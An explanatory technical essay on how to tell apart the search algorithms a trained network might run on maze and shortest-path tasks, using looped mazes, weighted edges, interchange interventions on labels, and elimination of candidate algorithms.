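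In the four-cell tree maze with start A and goal D, cell C's only neighbor is A, so dead-end filling discards C and leaves the path A, B, D. The method works on every tree maze. It never discards a cell on the path, because the rule protects the start and goal, and every other path cell keeps its two neighbors on the path. All remaining cells lie on branches off the path. A branch without loops always has a dead end to discard, so the method eventually removes every branch.

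*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a version of dead-end filling that spreads marks along the corridors. The start and the goal receive positive marks, and the dead ends receive negative ones. A junction stays unmarked until all but one of its branches have a mark. It then becomes positive if any of those marks is positive, and negative if all of them are negative. Because marks spread from the start and goal as well as from the dead ends, the intermediate states differ from those of an algorithm that simply discards dead ends.

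The post also explains that tree mazes are weak tests because they have only one path from start to goal, so a solver that finds any path has found the shortest. Depth-first search passes, as does a solver that follows a wall and then removes its detours. A network that scores perfectly on tree mazes could therefore be using many algorithms other than the four that measure distance.

Loops remove many dead ends. Opening the wall between C and D in the four-cell maze gives every cell two neighbors, so dead-end filling returns all four cells, while shortest-path search returns A–B–D or A–C–D. Dead-end filling also returns every node of the six-node ring, whichever two are the start and the goal.

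Detecting depth-first search requires a loop whose two routes to the goal differ in length. On the ring, with s as the start and a as the goal, the shortest route is s–p–a. A depth-first search that tries q first returns s–q–b–x–a, which has four steps. One that tries p first returns the shortest route to a but takes the long way when the goal is b. Testing both goals therefore detects depth-first search whichever neighbor it tries first from s.

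An experimenter can also put the loop off the correct path. Suppose a corridor branches off that path and ends in a block of four cells that form a loop. The route from start to goal is still unique, because a traveler who enters the corridor has to come back the same way. Shortest-path search and depth-first search both return that route. Dead-end filling leaves the block and the corridor in place, because each cell in the block has at least two neighbors. This input therefore separates dead-end filling from algorithms that return a single path, and it does so without making the correct path ambiguous.

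*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) produces loops at random. Its method generates a tree maze, then opens each remaining wall with probability p. At p = 0 the maze stays a tree, and any opened wall creates a loop. The paper's accuracy measure accepts only a valid path of minimal length, so dead-end filling scores zero on a maze where it leaves extra cells. The paper also implements dead-end filling and compares a network's output directly with the algorithm's, even when the network's answer is wrong. This comparison is more informative than accuracy because a network can fail on a looped maze in many ways, and few of them leave exactly the cells that dead-end filling leaves.

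### Branches, corridors and ties

Knutson and colleagues distinguish emulation, where a network matches an algorithm's outputs, from the case where the network's successive states match the algorithm's. Edits inside an ordinary tree maze can help test for matching states, even when every candidate algorithm returns the same path.

Take a path s–u–v–g from the start s to the goal g. Attach a dead-end branch e1–e2 to the start, with e1 next to s, and let a corridor f1–f2 continue past the goal, with f1 next to g. The answer is s–u–v–g whatever the method, but searches in different directions and with different stopping rules label different cells:

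| Search | Labels on e1 and e2 | Labels on f1 and f2 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, stops at the goal | 1, 2 | none |
| Forward, runs to completion | 1, 2 | 4, 5 |
| Backward, stops at the start | none | 1, 2 |
| Backward, runs to completion | 4, 5 | 1, 2 |

Together, the branch at the start and the corridor past the goal help tell the algorithms apart. A network with distance labels on e1 and e2 but not on f1 or f2 would be consistent with a forward search that stops early. If all four cells have labels, the sizes of the labels show the direction of the search. Bidirectional search, which alternates between a search from the start and one from the goal, would label both e1 and f1 with 1 in its first moves, whereas a forward search cannot reach f1 before its fourth round.

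Adding a third cell, e3, to the branch can distinguish between similar stopping rules. Like the goal, e3 is three steps from s. If the search processes v before e2, Moore's Algorithm A labels the goal and stops with e3 still blank. Dijkstra's algorithm stops only when it settles the goal, so it first processes e2, whose label is smaller than the goal's, and labels e3.

Dead ends also distinguish breadth-first search from dead-end filling, whose outputs on a tree maze are always identical. In the maze with two-cell branches, breadth-first search reaches e1 before e2. Dead-end filling discards e2 in its first step and e1 in its second, so activity moves from the tip of the branch toward the path. A longer branch makes this difference in direction easier to detect.

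Routes of equal length test only how a search chooses between them. In an open two-by-two block with the start in the lower left cell and the goal in the upper right, a solver can go right and then up, or up and then right. Brown University's *Lec20 whiteboard* (2022), from a course that compares maze searches, has each search check neighbors in the order right, up, left, down, and notes that another order can number the cells differently. With that order, breadth-first search reaches the lower right cell first and records it as the goal's predecessor, so the path goes right and then up.

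A solver that stores no predecessors and traces its path back from the goal in the same neighbor order would try left before down and return the other path. If it tried down before left, it would return the same path as breadth-first search. An experimenter who doesn't know the neighbor order therefore learns little about the algorithm from which tied path it prefers. If the network outputs only a distance, the experimenter can't see which path it chose.

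### Selecting mazes whose traces differ

Most randomly generated mazes contain some branches, but several algorithms may still happen to take the same steps through a maze. In a corridor without branches, for example, breadth-first and depth-first search both go straight to the goal. *Library of Layers (LoL)* (Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) therefore filters its mazes before training. The network writes out a trace, which is the ordered list of cells a strategy visits, and then the solution path. The five strategies are breadth-first search, depth-first search, bidirectional search, dead-end filling that scans the grid row by row, and A*. A* ranks waiting cells by the distance traveled so far plus an estimate of the distance remaining, here the number of rows and columns to the goal, ignoring walls.

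All the mazes are loop-free and cover an eight-by-eight grid, so the solution path is the same for every strategy and only the trace can tell them apart. Rahmani and colleagues keep a maze only if it meets these conditions:

- Each strategy has a unique solving trace.
- The solution path has at least 12 cells.
- Depth-first search backtracks at least once.
- Breadth-first search expands at least three cells off the solution path.

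The selection left 7.2 million mazes, each with one training sequence per strategy, for a total of 36 million sequences. In the paper's sample maze, the path has 14 cells. The trace of breadth-first search lists 33 cells, including all 14 on the path. The trace of dead-end filling lists only the 50 grid cells that are not on the path.

The conditions on length and backtracking already distinguish most of the traces. A depth-first trace that backtracks visits some cells twice, which breadth-first search and A* never do in these tree mazes. Bidirectional search lists the goal second, and the goal cannot be the start's neighbor because the path has 12 cells. Dead-end filling never lists the start.

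Breadth-first search and A* can still produce the same trace. Suppose the start is in the upper left corner, the goal is in the lower right, and every cell's route from the start runs only right or down. The distance traveled plus the estimated distance remaining is then 14 for every cell, so if A* breaks ties by order of arrival, it visits the cells in the same order as breadth-first search. Such a maze can satisfy the requirements on path length, backtracking and off-path cells. Only the requirement of a "unique solving trace per strategy" could exclude it, and that phrase may mean either that the strategies' traces differ from one another or only that each strategy has one definite trace. To guarantee that the traces differ, an experimenter can run all the candidate algorithms on each maze and discard any maze on which two traces match.

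### The limits of an unweighted format

In an unweighted maze format, no edit can make two correct shortest-path algorithms report different distances, because the maze alone determines the distance between two cells. Adding loops can expose dead-end filling, which does not always find the shortest path. Breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford, however, report the same distances on every maze unless a fixed number of layers stops one of them too soon.

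Replacing each edge of length w with w edges of length 1 encodes lengths in the format, but it also makes breadth-first search a correct solver for the weighted graph. In the four-node graph, the direct edge from s to c becomes a path of ten edges with nine new nodes. Breadth-first search then reaches c through a and b after three steps and returns the correct route. The intermediate difference also disappears, because Bellman-Ford no longer puts a provisional 10 on c. The replacement doesn't work for negative lengths, because a path cannot have a negative number of edges.

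An experimenter can separate such algorithms by output only with inputs outside the training format, and a failure on those inputs has more than one explanation. Suppose a network trained on unweighted mazes receives an input that marks the direct edge with a length of 10, and it still takes that edge. It may run breadth-first search, or it may run Bellman-Ford with a step length of 1 built into its weights, since training never required it to read lengths. The unfamiliar number may also have disrupted a computation that resembles neither algorithm. In discussing their study's limitations, Knutson and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that it is not settled what counts as learning an algorithm, or which changes to the test inputs are reasonable.

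Success would be easier to interpret. If a network trained only on edges of length 1 found the three-step detour on many weighted graphs, that would be strong evidence against plain breadth-first search.

Controls can help identify why a network fails. If the direct edge has weight 2 instead of 10, the input is about as unfamiliar, but every algorithm in the comparison returns that edge. A network that also fails on this input has a problem with the format, so its answer at weight 10 shows little about search. Knutson and colleagues also tested mazes with a different kind of start. The start always had exactly one open neighbor in the original training mazes, and they moved it to cells with several. The candidate algorithms, including dead-end filling and shortest-path search, should all solve these mazes, so the networks' errors on them are evidence against an exact match with any of the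 algorithms.

Training the network further on the new format would make the inputs familiar, but the retrained network may solve weighted graphs by a procedure that the original never used. Knutson and colleagues suspected such a change in procedure when they trained networks on data that included a few looped mazes.

The table lists the edits according to what they separate and what they require of the format.

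| Edit | Algorithms that part | Where they differ | What the format must express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long direct edge beside a cheaper detour | Breadth-first search from Dijkstra's algorithm, Bellman-Ford and value iteration | Output | A length for each edge |
| The same, with a node beyond the end of the long edge | Dijkstra's algorithm from Bellman-Ford | Intermediate state | A length for each edge |
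| Negative edge | Dijkstra's algorithm without reopening from Bellman-Ford and value iteration | Output | Negative lengths and one-way edges |
| Moves that can fail | Value iteration from searches that treat every move as one step | Output | A chance of success for each move |
| Cut-off cells | Value iteration from zero without a discount from Bellman-Ford and breadth-first search | Intermediate state, and output if the network reports a value for each cell | Closed regions, and an answer for "no route" |
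| Loop between start and goal | Dead-end filling from shortest-path search; depth-first search too if the sides are unequal | Output | Loops |
| Loop at the end of a side branch | Dead-end filling from algorithms that return a single path | Output | Loops |
| Branches at the start and goal | Forward from backward search; breadth-first search from dead-end filling | Intermediate state | Tree mazes are enough |
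| Corridor past the goal | Searches that stop at the goal from searches that run to completion | Intermediate state | Tree mazes are enough |
| Routes of equal length | Tie-breaking rules | Output if it is a path, but not if it is a distance | Loops |

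## Interventions that separate algorithms no input can separate

Edge lengths separate breadth-first search from Bellman-Ford, but they do not separate Bellman-Ford from value iteration. Suppose value iteration uses no discount, every move succeeds, the goal's label stays at 0 and every other label starts at infinity. On any weighted graph without negative cycles, the two algorithms then hold the same label on every node after every round, so reading the labels can't show which algorithm produced them. The remaining option is to overwrite a label during the run and see what happens to it in later rounds.

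### Why Bellman-Ford and value iteration hold the same labels

Let s be the start for Bellman-Ford and the goal for value iteration. Both algorithms minimize costs here, so their labels have the same sign. In each round, Bellman-Ford gives a node v the smallest of its old label and the sums label(u) + w(u,v) for its neighbors u. Value iteration uses the smallest of the sums, without considering v's old label, and keeps the label of s at 0.

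For nodes other than s, the only difference is therefore the comparison with the old label, which *Non-adaptive Bellman-Ford* (2024) treats as part of relaxing an edge. In *Semicontractive Dynamic Programming*, Bertsekas describes the general form of value iteration, which takes the best value over the available choices without comparing it with the state's previous value.

The proof uses walks, which are paths that may visit a node more than once. The claim is that after k rounds of either algorithm, the label of v is the smallest total weight of any walk from s to v with at most k edges, or infinity if none exists. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois state this as a lemma for Bellman-Ford and leave the induction as an exercise.

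Before the first round, the claim is true because the only walk with no edges stays at s and has total weight 0. Suppose it is true after k − 1 rounds.

- In Bellman-Ford, a walk to v with at most k edges either has at most k − 1 edges or has exactly k. The old label of v covers the shorter walks. A walk with k edges consists of a walk with k − 1 edges to some neighbor u, followed by the edge from u to v, so the sums cover it.
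- In value iteration, take any v other than s. Every walk from s to v has at least one edge, so it has a last edge, from some neighbor u. The part before that edge is a walk to u with at most k − 1 edges. The sums therefore cover all the walks, including the shorter ones, and the old label would add nothing.
- The cheapest walk from s to itself costs 0, since standing still costs nothing and no round trip costs less in a graph without negative cycles. Both algorithms therefore keep 0 on s.

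The claim is then true after k rounds too. For example, in the four-node graph with a direct edge of length 10 from s to c, both algorithms give c the labels 10, 10 and 3, which are the lengths of the shortest walks with at most one, two and three edges. With n nodes, the labels are the true distances after at most n − 1 rounds. The reason, given in Dartmouth lecture notes, is that removing loops from a walk never makes it longer if no loop has negative length, and a path without loops has at most n − 1 edges.

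Holding the label of s at 0 is essential. The University of Washington's *Shortest Paths with Dynamic Programming* begins with a recurrence that has neither the self-comparison nor a fixed s, and it computes the length of the shortest walk with exactly k edges. On a graph with a single edge of length 1 between s and a, this recurrence would give a the labels 1, infinity and 3 after rounds 1, 2 and 3. The slides change "exactly" to "at most" by including the old label among the values compared in the minimum. Fixing s at 0 has the same effect because a walk can stay at s for any number of rounds without adding length.

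The other conditions also matter. If an edge of length 1 runs from s to a and one of length −2 runs back, Bellman-Ford lowers the label of s to −1 in round 2, but value iteration leaves it at 0. The starting value must also be infinity, because a stand-in such as 1000 separates the two algorithms on unreached nodes, as it did on the cut-off cells.

Under the stated conditions, the self-comparison never affects an undisturbed run. Even a network trained to reproduce the labels of every round would fit its training data equally well with or without the comparison. Researchers have nevertheless found it in at least one trained network.

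TU Delft's *Algoritmiek Shortest Paths* teaches the update rule without the self-comparison as Bellman-Ford, while engineers who work on networks of communicating devices call it adaptive Bellman-Ford. To avoid confusion, a test report should give the update rule along with the algorithm's name.

### Lowering a label in a corridor

The base input is a corridor of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6, with the start at cell 0. The search runs for twelve rounds. After round 6, every label is correct and cell 4 holds 4. The source input is the same corridor with the start at cell 3, and its cell 4 holds 1 after round 6. The experimenter copies that 1 into cell 4 of the base run after round 6, then runs the remaining six rounds.

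The two algorithms that update every cell in each round develop as follows:

| Round | Bellman-Ford, cells 0 to 6 | Value iteration, cells 0 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 6, after the overwrite | 0, 1, 2, 3, 1, 5, 6 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 1, 5, 6 |
| 7 | 0, 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, 6 | 0, 1, 2, 2, 4, 2, 6 |
| 8 | 0, 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 3 |
| 9 | 0, 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 6 |
| 10 | 0, 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 |
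| 11 | 0, 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 12 | 0, 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |

In Bellman-Ford, cell 4 keeps the label 1 because updates from its neighbors never produce a smaller one. It acts like a second start with a label of 1, so cell 6, two steps away, ends with 3. In value iteration, cell 4's label is recalculated from its neighbors' labels without using its own, and after five further rounds every label in the corridor is correct again.

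Breadth-first search and Dijkstra's algorithm process one cell at a time, and the corridor has only one cell at each distance, so one of their steps corresponds to one round. After six steps, both have processed cells 0 to 5, and only cell 6 is left. When breadth-first search processes cell 6, it skips cell 5 as already visited. Dijkstra's algorithm computes a label of 7 for cell 5 but keeps the existing label of 5 because it is lower. Neither algorithm returns to cell 4, so the false label on that cell never spreads.

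The label of cell 6 therefore depends on the algorithm and on the time of the reading:

| Algorithm | Cell 6 after two further rounds | Cell 6 after five further rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 6 | 6 |
| Dijkstra's algorithm | 6 | 6 |
| Bellman-Ford | 3 | 3 |
| Value iteration | 3 | 6 |

Neither column is enough to identify value iteration. It matches Bellman-Ford after two rounds and the other two algorithms after five.

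The pattern arises because, after r further rounds, value iteration has spread the false 1 from cell 4 along walks of exactly r edges, while Bellman-Ford has spread it along walks of at most r edges. Every walk from cell 4 to cell 6 has an even number of edges, so in value iteration the false label can affect cell 6 only after an even number of rounds, when it contributes 1 + r. After one to five rounds, cell 6 holds 6, 3, 6, 5 and 6. An experimenter who checked it only after three rounds would see a 6 and might wrongly conclude that the error had gone.

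A result of 6 at both times is hard to interpret without a control. Breadth-first search and Dijkstra's algorithm would produce it, but so would a network that made no use of the overwritten activations. One control is to copy the same 1 into cell 4 after round 4, before cells 5 and 6 have labels. All four algorithms then label cell 5 with 2 and cell 6 with 3 within two rounds. If a network gives 3 for cell 6 in this control but still gives 6 when cell 4 is overwritten after round 6, it uses the label once and does not read it again.

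Overwriting can also raise a label. Suppose the source has a wall between cells 3 and 4, so that cell 4 still holds infinity after round 6, and the experimenter copies that infinity into the base. In Bellman-Ford, cell 4 returns to 4 in the next round and no other cell changes. In value iteration, cell 5 can't use cell 4's usual label in that round, so it rises to 7, one more than cell 6's label. A round later cell 6 rises to 8, one more than cell 5's label, and in the following round it returns to 6. Cell 6 therefore separates the two algorithms only if the experimenter reads it exactly two rounds after the overwrite.

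### Why value iteration recovers slowly

Value iteration corrects cell 4 after one round, but by then cells 3 and 5 have each used the false 1 to calculate a label of 2. In the next round, cell 4 uses those labels and drops to 3. The lowest false label in the corridor is 1 after the overwrite, then 2, 3, 4 and 5 in the following rounds.

*Robustness of the Adaptive Bellman-Ford Algorithm* (Mo, Dasgupta and Beal, 2019) proves that this minimum must rise by at least the length of the shortest edge each round. A label that is too low can only come from a neighbor whose label was also too low, and the step between them adds the length of an edge. *Convergence and Robustness Bounds for Distributed Asynchronous Shortest-Path* (Miller, Bianchi and Dörfler, 2025) turns this into an upper limit on recovery time. When all nodes update together, the limit is the largest true distance minus the lowest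 false label, divided by the length of the shortest edge and rounded up. For the corridor, the limit is (6 − 1)/1 = 5 rounds, exactly the time recovery takes.

Short edges slow recovery from labels that are too low. Mo and colleagues show that in two rounds such a label can rise by at most twice the length of the shortest edge at its node. If cell 4 had a side cell only 0.1 steps away, the two cells would pass the error back and forth, and cell 4 would need about 30 rounds to recover for good. On such a graph, a network that runs value iteration could look like Bellman-Ford for a long time. In Mo and colleagues' simulations with 500 nodes, every label that was too high became correct within 4 rounds, while labels that were too low took much longer.

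Internet engineers call the same behavior "counting to infinity". In distance-vector routing, each router sends its neighbors its estimated distance to each destination, and they add the cost of the link. *RIP Version 2* (Malkin, 1998), the specification of one such protocol, gives an example with three routers, A, B and C, that are all connected to each other and reach a fourth router, D, through B. When the link from B to D fails, A and C still report their old distances of 3, so B calculates a distance of 4 to the destination through one of them. All three distances then rise together, to 5, 6 and so on. They stop at 11 and 12, when a high-cost direct link from C to D becomes the best route.

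The false label in the corridor also survives because neighbors recalculate from values they themselves supplied. The three routers form a triangle, so the error can reach each of them in every round and their distances rise together. Neighboring cells in a corridor can only pass the error back and forth, so the readings alternate. In routing, the false values were correct until the link failed. If no other route exists, the distances keep rising until they reach 16, the number RIP uses for infinity.

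Bellman-Ford's rule would avoid the slow rise, but Malkin notes that a router that keeps its lowest distance until a lower one arrives cannot correct an estimate that is too low. RIP therefore makes a router accept a higher distance if it comes from the neighbor that supplied the current route. A search with this rule is another candidate. Like Bellman-Ford, it compares new labels with old ones, but it can also recover from a false low label.

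### Changing a label on the six-node ring

The corridor does not separate breadth-first search from Dijkstra's algorithm, because only one cell is waiting when the overwrite happens. On the ring with routes s–p–a–x and s–q–b–x, two nodes can wait at once. After expanding s, p and q in that order, both algorithms have labeled a and b with 2 but not yet expanded them, and x has no label.

The source is the chain s–p–q–a, where a has the label 3 after three expansions or three rounds. The experimenter copies this label into a on the ring.

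- **Breadth-first search** still takes a first, because a entered the queue before b. It labels x with 3 + 1 = 4. When it processes b, it skips x as already visited, so the final labels of a and x are 3 and 4.
- **Dijkstra's algorithm** takes b first, because 2 is now the smallest label in its queue, and labels x with 3. When it processes a, the offer of 4 does not improve on that. The final labels are 3 and 3.
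- **Bellman-Ford and value iteration** have already labeled x with 3 after three rounds. In round 4, a recalculates its label from p and returns to 2, while b keeps x at 3. The final labels are 2 and 3.

This intervention separates breadth-first search from Dijkstra's algorithm because only Dijkstra's algorithm uses labels to decide which node comes next. It doesn't separate Bellman-Ford from value iteration, since both can lower a label that is too high. Copying a 1 into a instead, from a graph in which a is next to s, has the opposite effect:

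| Overwritten label | Breadth-first search: final a, x | Dijkstra's algorithm: final a, x | Bellman-Ford: final a, x | Value iteration: final a, x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 3 | 3, 4 | 3, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| a = 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 |

### Conventions that change the predictions

An overwrite creates a situation that the designers of an algorithm had no reason to consider, so implementations that agree on every input may react to it differently. The predictions above assume that the overwrite changes only the label. The visited set, the queue and the set of settled nodes stay as they were, except that Dijkstra's algorithm uses the new label to rank the node. Breadth-first search never relabels a visited node, and Dijkstra's algorithm never reopens a settled one. Bellman-Ford and value iteration recompute every node simultaneously in each round, apart from the fixed start. Other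 conventions give other results:

- **The order of neighbors.** If breadth-first search visits q before p, it processes b before a and labels x with 3. Its final labels for a = 3 are then the same as those of Dijkstra's algorithm. An experimenter who doesn't know the order can repeat the test with b, because one of the two overwrites will reach x through the node at the front of the queue.
- **Whole levels at once.** Moore's Algorithm A has already given x a 3 by the third round and ends with a = 3 and x = 3.
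- **Skipping unchanged nodes.** Slides from the University of Washington and TU Delft recommend a faster Bellman-Ford that ignores nodes whose labels did not change in the previous round. If the overwrite does not count as a change, the false 1 in the corridor never spreads, and cell 6 stays at 6. On the ring, a keeps its 3.
- **Stopping early.** Seven cells need only six rounds, so a standard Bellman-Ford would stop just when the experimenter overwrites cell 4. This is why the corridor run has twelve rounds.
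- **Updating in place.** If value iteration sweeps the corridor from cell 0 to cell 6 and uses each new label immediately, cell 6 reads 5 after the first sweep and 6 after the second.
- **Blocked moves.** Some planners let a traveler walk into a wall, which costs one step and changes nothing else. The false label can then also wait in a cell at a cost of 1 per round, and cell 6 reads 3, 4, 5 and 6 after two to five rounds.

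A candidate for such a test is therefore an exact program, including the parts that don't affect any ordinary run. If a network's cell 6 stays at 6 in the corridor, this rules out plain Bellman-Ford under the alignment in use, but not the version that skips unchanged nodes.

### Which values an experimenter can copy

Under Geiger and colleagues' definition, an intervention can set a variable to any value in its range, but an interchange intervention can only set it to a value that some source input produces. When every edge has length 1, Bellman-Ford's labels go straight from infinity to the true distance, so the only values available to copy after round k are infinity and the whole numbers from 0 to k. For example, no source input can produce a 3 after round 2, a 2.5 at any time, or a 0 for a node other than that run's start node.

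In the ring test, this limit means that a 3 for node a becomes available only after round 3, and by then Bellman-Ford and value iteration have already labeled x. Similarly, in a search that expands one node at a time, no label can exceed the number of expansions so far. The chain produces the 3 as early as possible, since each expansion adds a node one step farther away.

The shape of the maze restricts the values further. In the seven-cell corridor, cell 4 is at most four steps from any other cell, so no choice of start gives it a finite label above 4. If a grid's cells are colored like a chessboard, every step changes the color, so walls can't change whether the distance between two cells is even or odd. When base and source share a start, copying can therefore only change a cell's label by an even number or switch it between finite and infinite.

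For the ring, the source may therefore need a different start. The ring fits in a block of two rows, with s, p and a above q, b and x, and a wall between p and b. Node a is always an even number of steps from s, so no arrangement of walls gives it a value of 3. If the source starts at q and has an extra wall between q and b, the search goes through s and p to a, which receives the value 3 after three expansions or three rounds.

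### Second routes that hide an effect

When the experimenter raises a's label to 3 on the ring, the route through a would give x a label of 4. The route through b still gives 3, so x stays at 3 in every round under both Bellman-Ford and value iteration. If q and b were removed, leaving the line s–p–a–x, the same overwrite would separate the two algorithms, because value iteration would raise x to 4 for one round while Bellman-Ford would keep it at 3.

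*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that methods that change one part of a network and look for a change in the output can miss redundant causes. If two parts are each sufficient for an effect, changing either one alone leaves the effect in place, and the experimenter may conclude that neither matters. Mueller expects the problem to be common in neural networks, since researchers can often remove large parts of a network without much loss in performance.

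One of his remedies is to intervene on sets of components. The chain s–p–q with both a and b attached to q is a source in which a and b each have the label 3. Copying both values blocks the second route:

| Overwritten labels | Breadth-first search: x | Dijkstra's algorithm: x | Bellman-Ford: x | Value iteration: x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 throughout | 3 throughout |
| a = 3 and b = 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 throughout | 4 for one round, then 3 |

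The joint overwrite separates Bellman-Ford from value iteration, but it no longer separates breadth-first search from Dijkstra's algorithm, because a and b are equal again. The overwrite of a alone is therefore still needed.

Mueller acknowledges that nobody can test every combination of components in a large network. Even seven labels have 127 non-empty subsets. The choice is easier with a search algorithm because the experimenter can predict which nodes can substitute for each other. To keep the effect from being hidden, the experimenter has to raise the label of at least one node on every shortest route to the cell being read. In a tree maze, one node on the path is enough.

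He also recommends changing components in both directions. This works on the ring because each new label is a minimum. The equally long route through b hides any increase in a but no decrease, so copying a 1 into a lowers x to 2. The lower value lasts for one round in value iteration and is permanent in the other three algorithms.

Breadth-first search involves what philosophers call preemption, where one cause prevents another from acting. In an ordinary run, a labels x first, so x is already visited when b reaches it. Raising b to 3 has no effect, although b would have labeled x if a wall had separated a from x. Mueller suggests disabling the known causes and then retesting the others.

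He also warns that dependence does not always carry over from one link to the next. If the experimenter sets p to infinity after round 1 on the ring, a remains at infinity in round 2. Node x can respond to a, as the copied 1 showed, but it still receives its 3 on time in round 3, through b. Tests on neighboring nodes can therefore establish each link between p and x without showing that a change to p reaches x.

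A tree maze leaves the algorithm no second route, but the network may still store the same label in two groups of activations. If the experimenter overwrites only one group, the network may use the other, and cell 6 would then stay at 6 in the corridor even if the network ran Bellman-Ford. The control after round 4 would detect this if the network used the second copy there too, because cell 6 would not drop to 3.

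### Combinations of values that no input produces

An interchange intervention combines values from real runs, but the combination itself may never occur in a real run. After the overwrite in the corridor, cell 4 holds 1, while its neighbors hold 3 and 5. In a completed run on unit-length edges, the labels of neighboring cells differ by at most 1, so no input leads to this state. We can still work out what each candidate algorithm would do, because its rules apply to any numbers. A trained network may not follow those rules here, because its training never included labels that conflict in this way.

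Mueller mentions an example from Neel Nanda in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Replacing both with their averages puts them at the center, a point that no input produces. Something similar could happen if a network stored a cell's distance partly in that cell's activations and partly in its neighbors'. Copying only one part would create a pair of values that encodes no distance, and later layers might respond in a way unrelated to search. The network could then match no candidate algorithm's prediction, even though it runs one of them on all ordinary inputs.

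As a control, the experimenter can copy the label of cell 4 from another maze in which cell 4 is also four steps from the start. The label stays the same, so the output should not change under any of the algorithms. If the network's answer does change, the overwritten activations carry something besides the label, and the experimenter should not interpret the other results until the alignment is better.

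The experimenter can also copy the labels of cells 4, 5 and 6 together from the run that starts at cell 3. The labels along the corridor are then 0, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, and the only conflict is between cells 3 and 4. Value iteration again returns cell 6's label to 6 after five rounds. But the other three algorithms all leave it at 3, so this version no longer separates Bellman-Ford from breadth-first search and Dijkstra's algorithm.

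A smaller change to cell 4 alone avoids that loss. If the source starts at cell 1, cell 4 is set to 3, which differs from its neighbors' labels by 0 and 2. After two further rounds, cell 6 holds 5 in Bellman-Ford and value iteration, and 6 in the other two algorithms. After five rounds, only Bellman-Ford still gives 5. This test separates the same algorithms as before, but an experimenter now has to distinguish 5 from 6 in the network's output, rather than 3 from 6 as in the original test.

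## Counting the algorithms that survive a given alignment

The corridor test and the ring test together separate all four search algorithms, though neither does so alone. An experimenter can combine such results by counting the surviving algorithms, the candidates whose predictions match the network on every test so far. The count is easiest to define when the alignment is fixed, so that the same activations represent a given cell's label for every candidate.

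### The procedure

1. List the candidates as exact programs, including details such as the order of neighbors and the stopping rule.
2. Compute what each candidate predicts for every intervention in the test set.
3. Group the candidates whose predictions are identical on all the interventions.
4. Run the interventions on the network, and discard every group whose predictions differ from the results by more than a stated tolerance.
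5. Report every candidate that remains.

The first three steps don't involve the network, so the experimenter knows in advance how far the tests can narrow the list. If two candidates fall into the same group, these tests can't distinguish them, and the test set needs another intervention.

For the four search algorithms, the predictions come from copying a 1 into cell 4 of the corridor after round 6, and a 3 into node a of the ring:

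| Algorithm | Distances on unweighted graphs | Corridor: cell 6 after two and five further rounds | Ring: final labels of a and x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | Correct | 6, 6 | 3, 4 |
| Dijkstra's algorithm | Correct | 6, 6 | 3, 3 |
| Bellman-Ford | Correct | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Value iteration | Correct | 3, 6 | 2, 3 |

All four algorithms output correct distances, so all four survive when a network passes every ordinary test. The corridor test divides them into three groups. Readings of 6 and 6 leave breadth-first search and Dijkstra's algorithm, 3 and 3 leave only Bellman-Ford, and 3 and 6 leave only value iteration. The ring test then separates the remaining pair, because x ends at 4 in breadth-first search and at 3 in Dijkstra's algorithm.

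A network could also give 6 after two rounds and 3 after five, which matches no candidate. A count of zero means that the network runs something not on the list, that the alignment is wrong, or that the overwrite disrupted the computation.

It helps to include a fifth candidate, a network that doesn't use the overwritten activations, because readings of 6 and 6 would then leave three candidates instead of two. On the ring, this network would give 2 for a and 3 for x. Dijkstra's algorithm also ends with 3 for x, so the experimenter has to read both nodes to tell the two apart.

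*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of elimination into a loop. The experimenter picks an intervention on which at least two survivors disagree, runs it, discards the candidates that the result contradicts, and repeats until no permitted intervention separates the survivors. If the true algorithm is on the list and the readings are exact, the loop never discards it, and every candidate left at the end agrees with the network on every permitted intervention. Each test removes at least one candidate, so a list of n candidates needs at most n − 1 tests.

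If each reading has two possible values, one reading can split four candidates into at most two groups, so no strategy can guarantee separating all four with fewer than two readings. Two are enough for the four search algorithms. Cell 6 after two further rounds reads 6 for one pair and 3 for the other. The experimenter then reads x on the ring to separate the first pair, or cell 6 after five rounds to separate the second.

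### Why a high average score is weak evidence

Researchers often report the IIA of a single algorithm without working out what its rivals would score. Suppose a network implements algorithm A exactly, and a rival B predicts a different result from A on a share r of the tests. B is wrong on those tests and right on the rest, so it scores 1 − r. If r is 1 percent, B scores 99 percent even though the network does not run it.

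The corridor example is small enough to check by hand. Suppose a network runs value iteration exactly. The experimenter starts every search at cell 0 and makes six source inputs, each with one wall in a different place. After round 6, the experimenter copies the label of one of cells 1 to 6 from the source into the base, and reads cell 6 five rounds later. This gives 36 combinations of wall and cell.

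If the wall is to the right of the copied cell, the copied label is correct and nothing changes. Otherwise the copied label is infinity. Bellman-Ford corrects it in the next round, and cell 6 ends with the label 6. In value iteration, each cell normally gets its label from the cell on its left, so the error moves one cell to the right per round. It reaches cell 6 after exactly five rounds only if it started at cell 1, which requires the wall to be between cells 0 and 1. Cell 6 then ends with the label 8. Only 1 of the 36 combinations separates the algorithms, so Bellman-Ford scores 35/36, or 97 percent.

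The score is very different if the experimenter moves the source's start instead of adding a wall. Seven possible starts and six cells to overwrite give 42 combinations, and the algorithms disagree on 30 of them. Bellman-Ford now scores 12/42, or 29 percent, with the same network, base input, alignment and time of reading.

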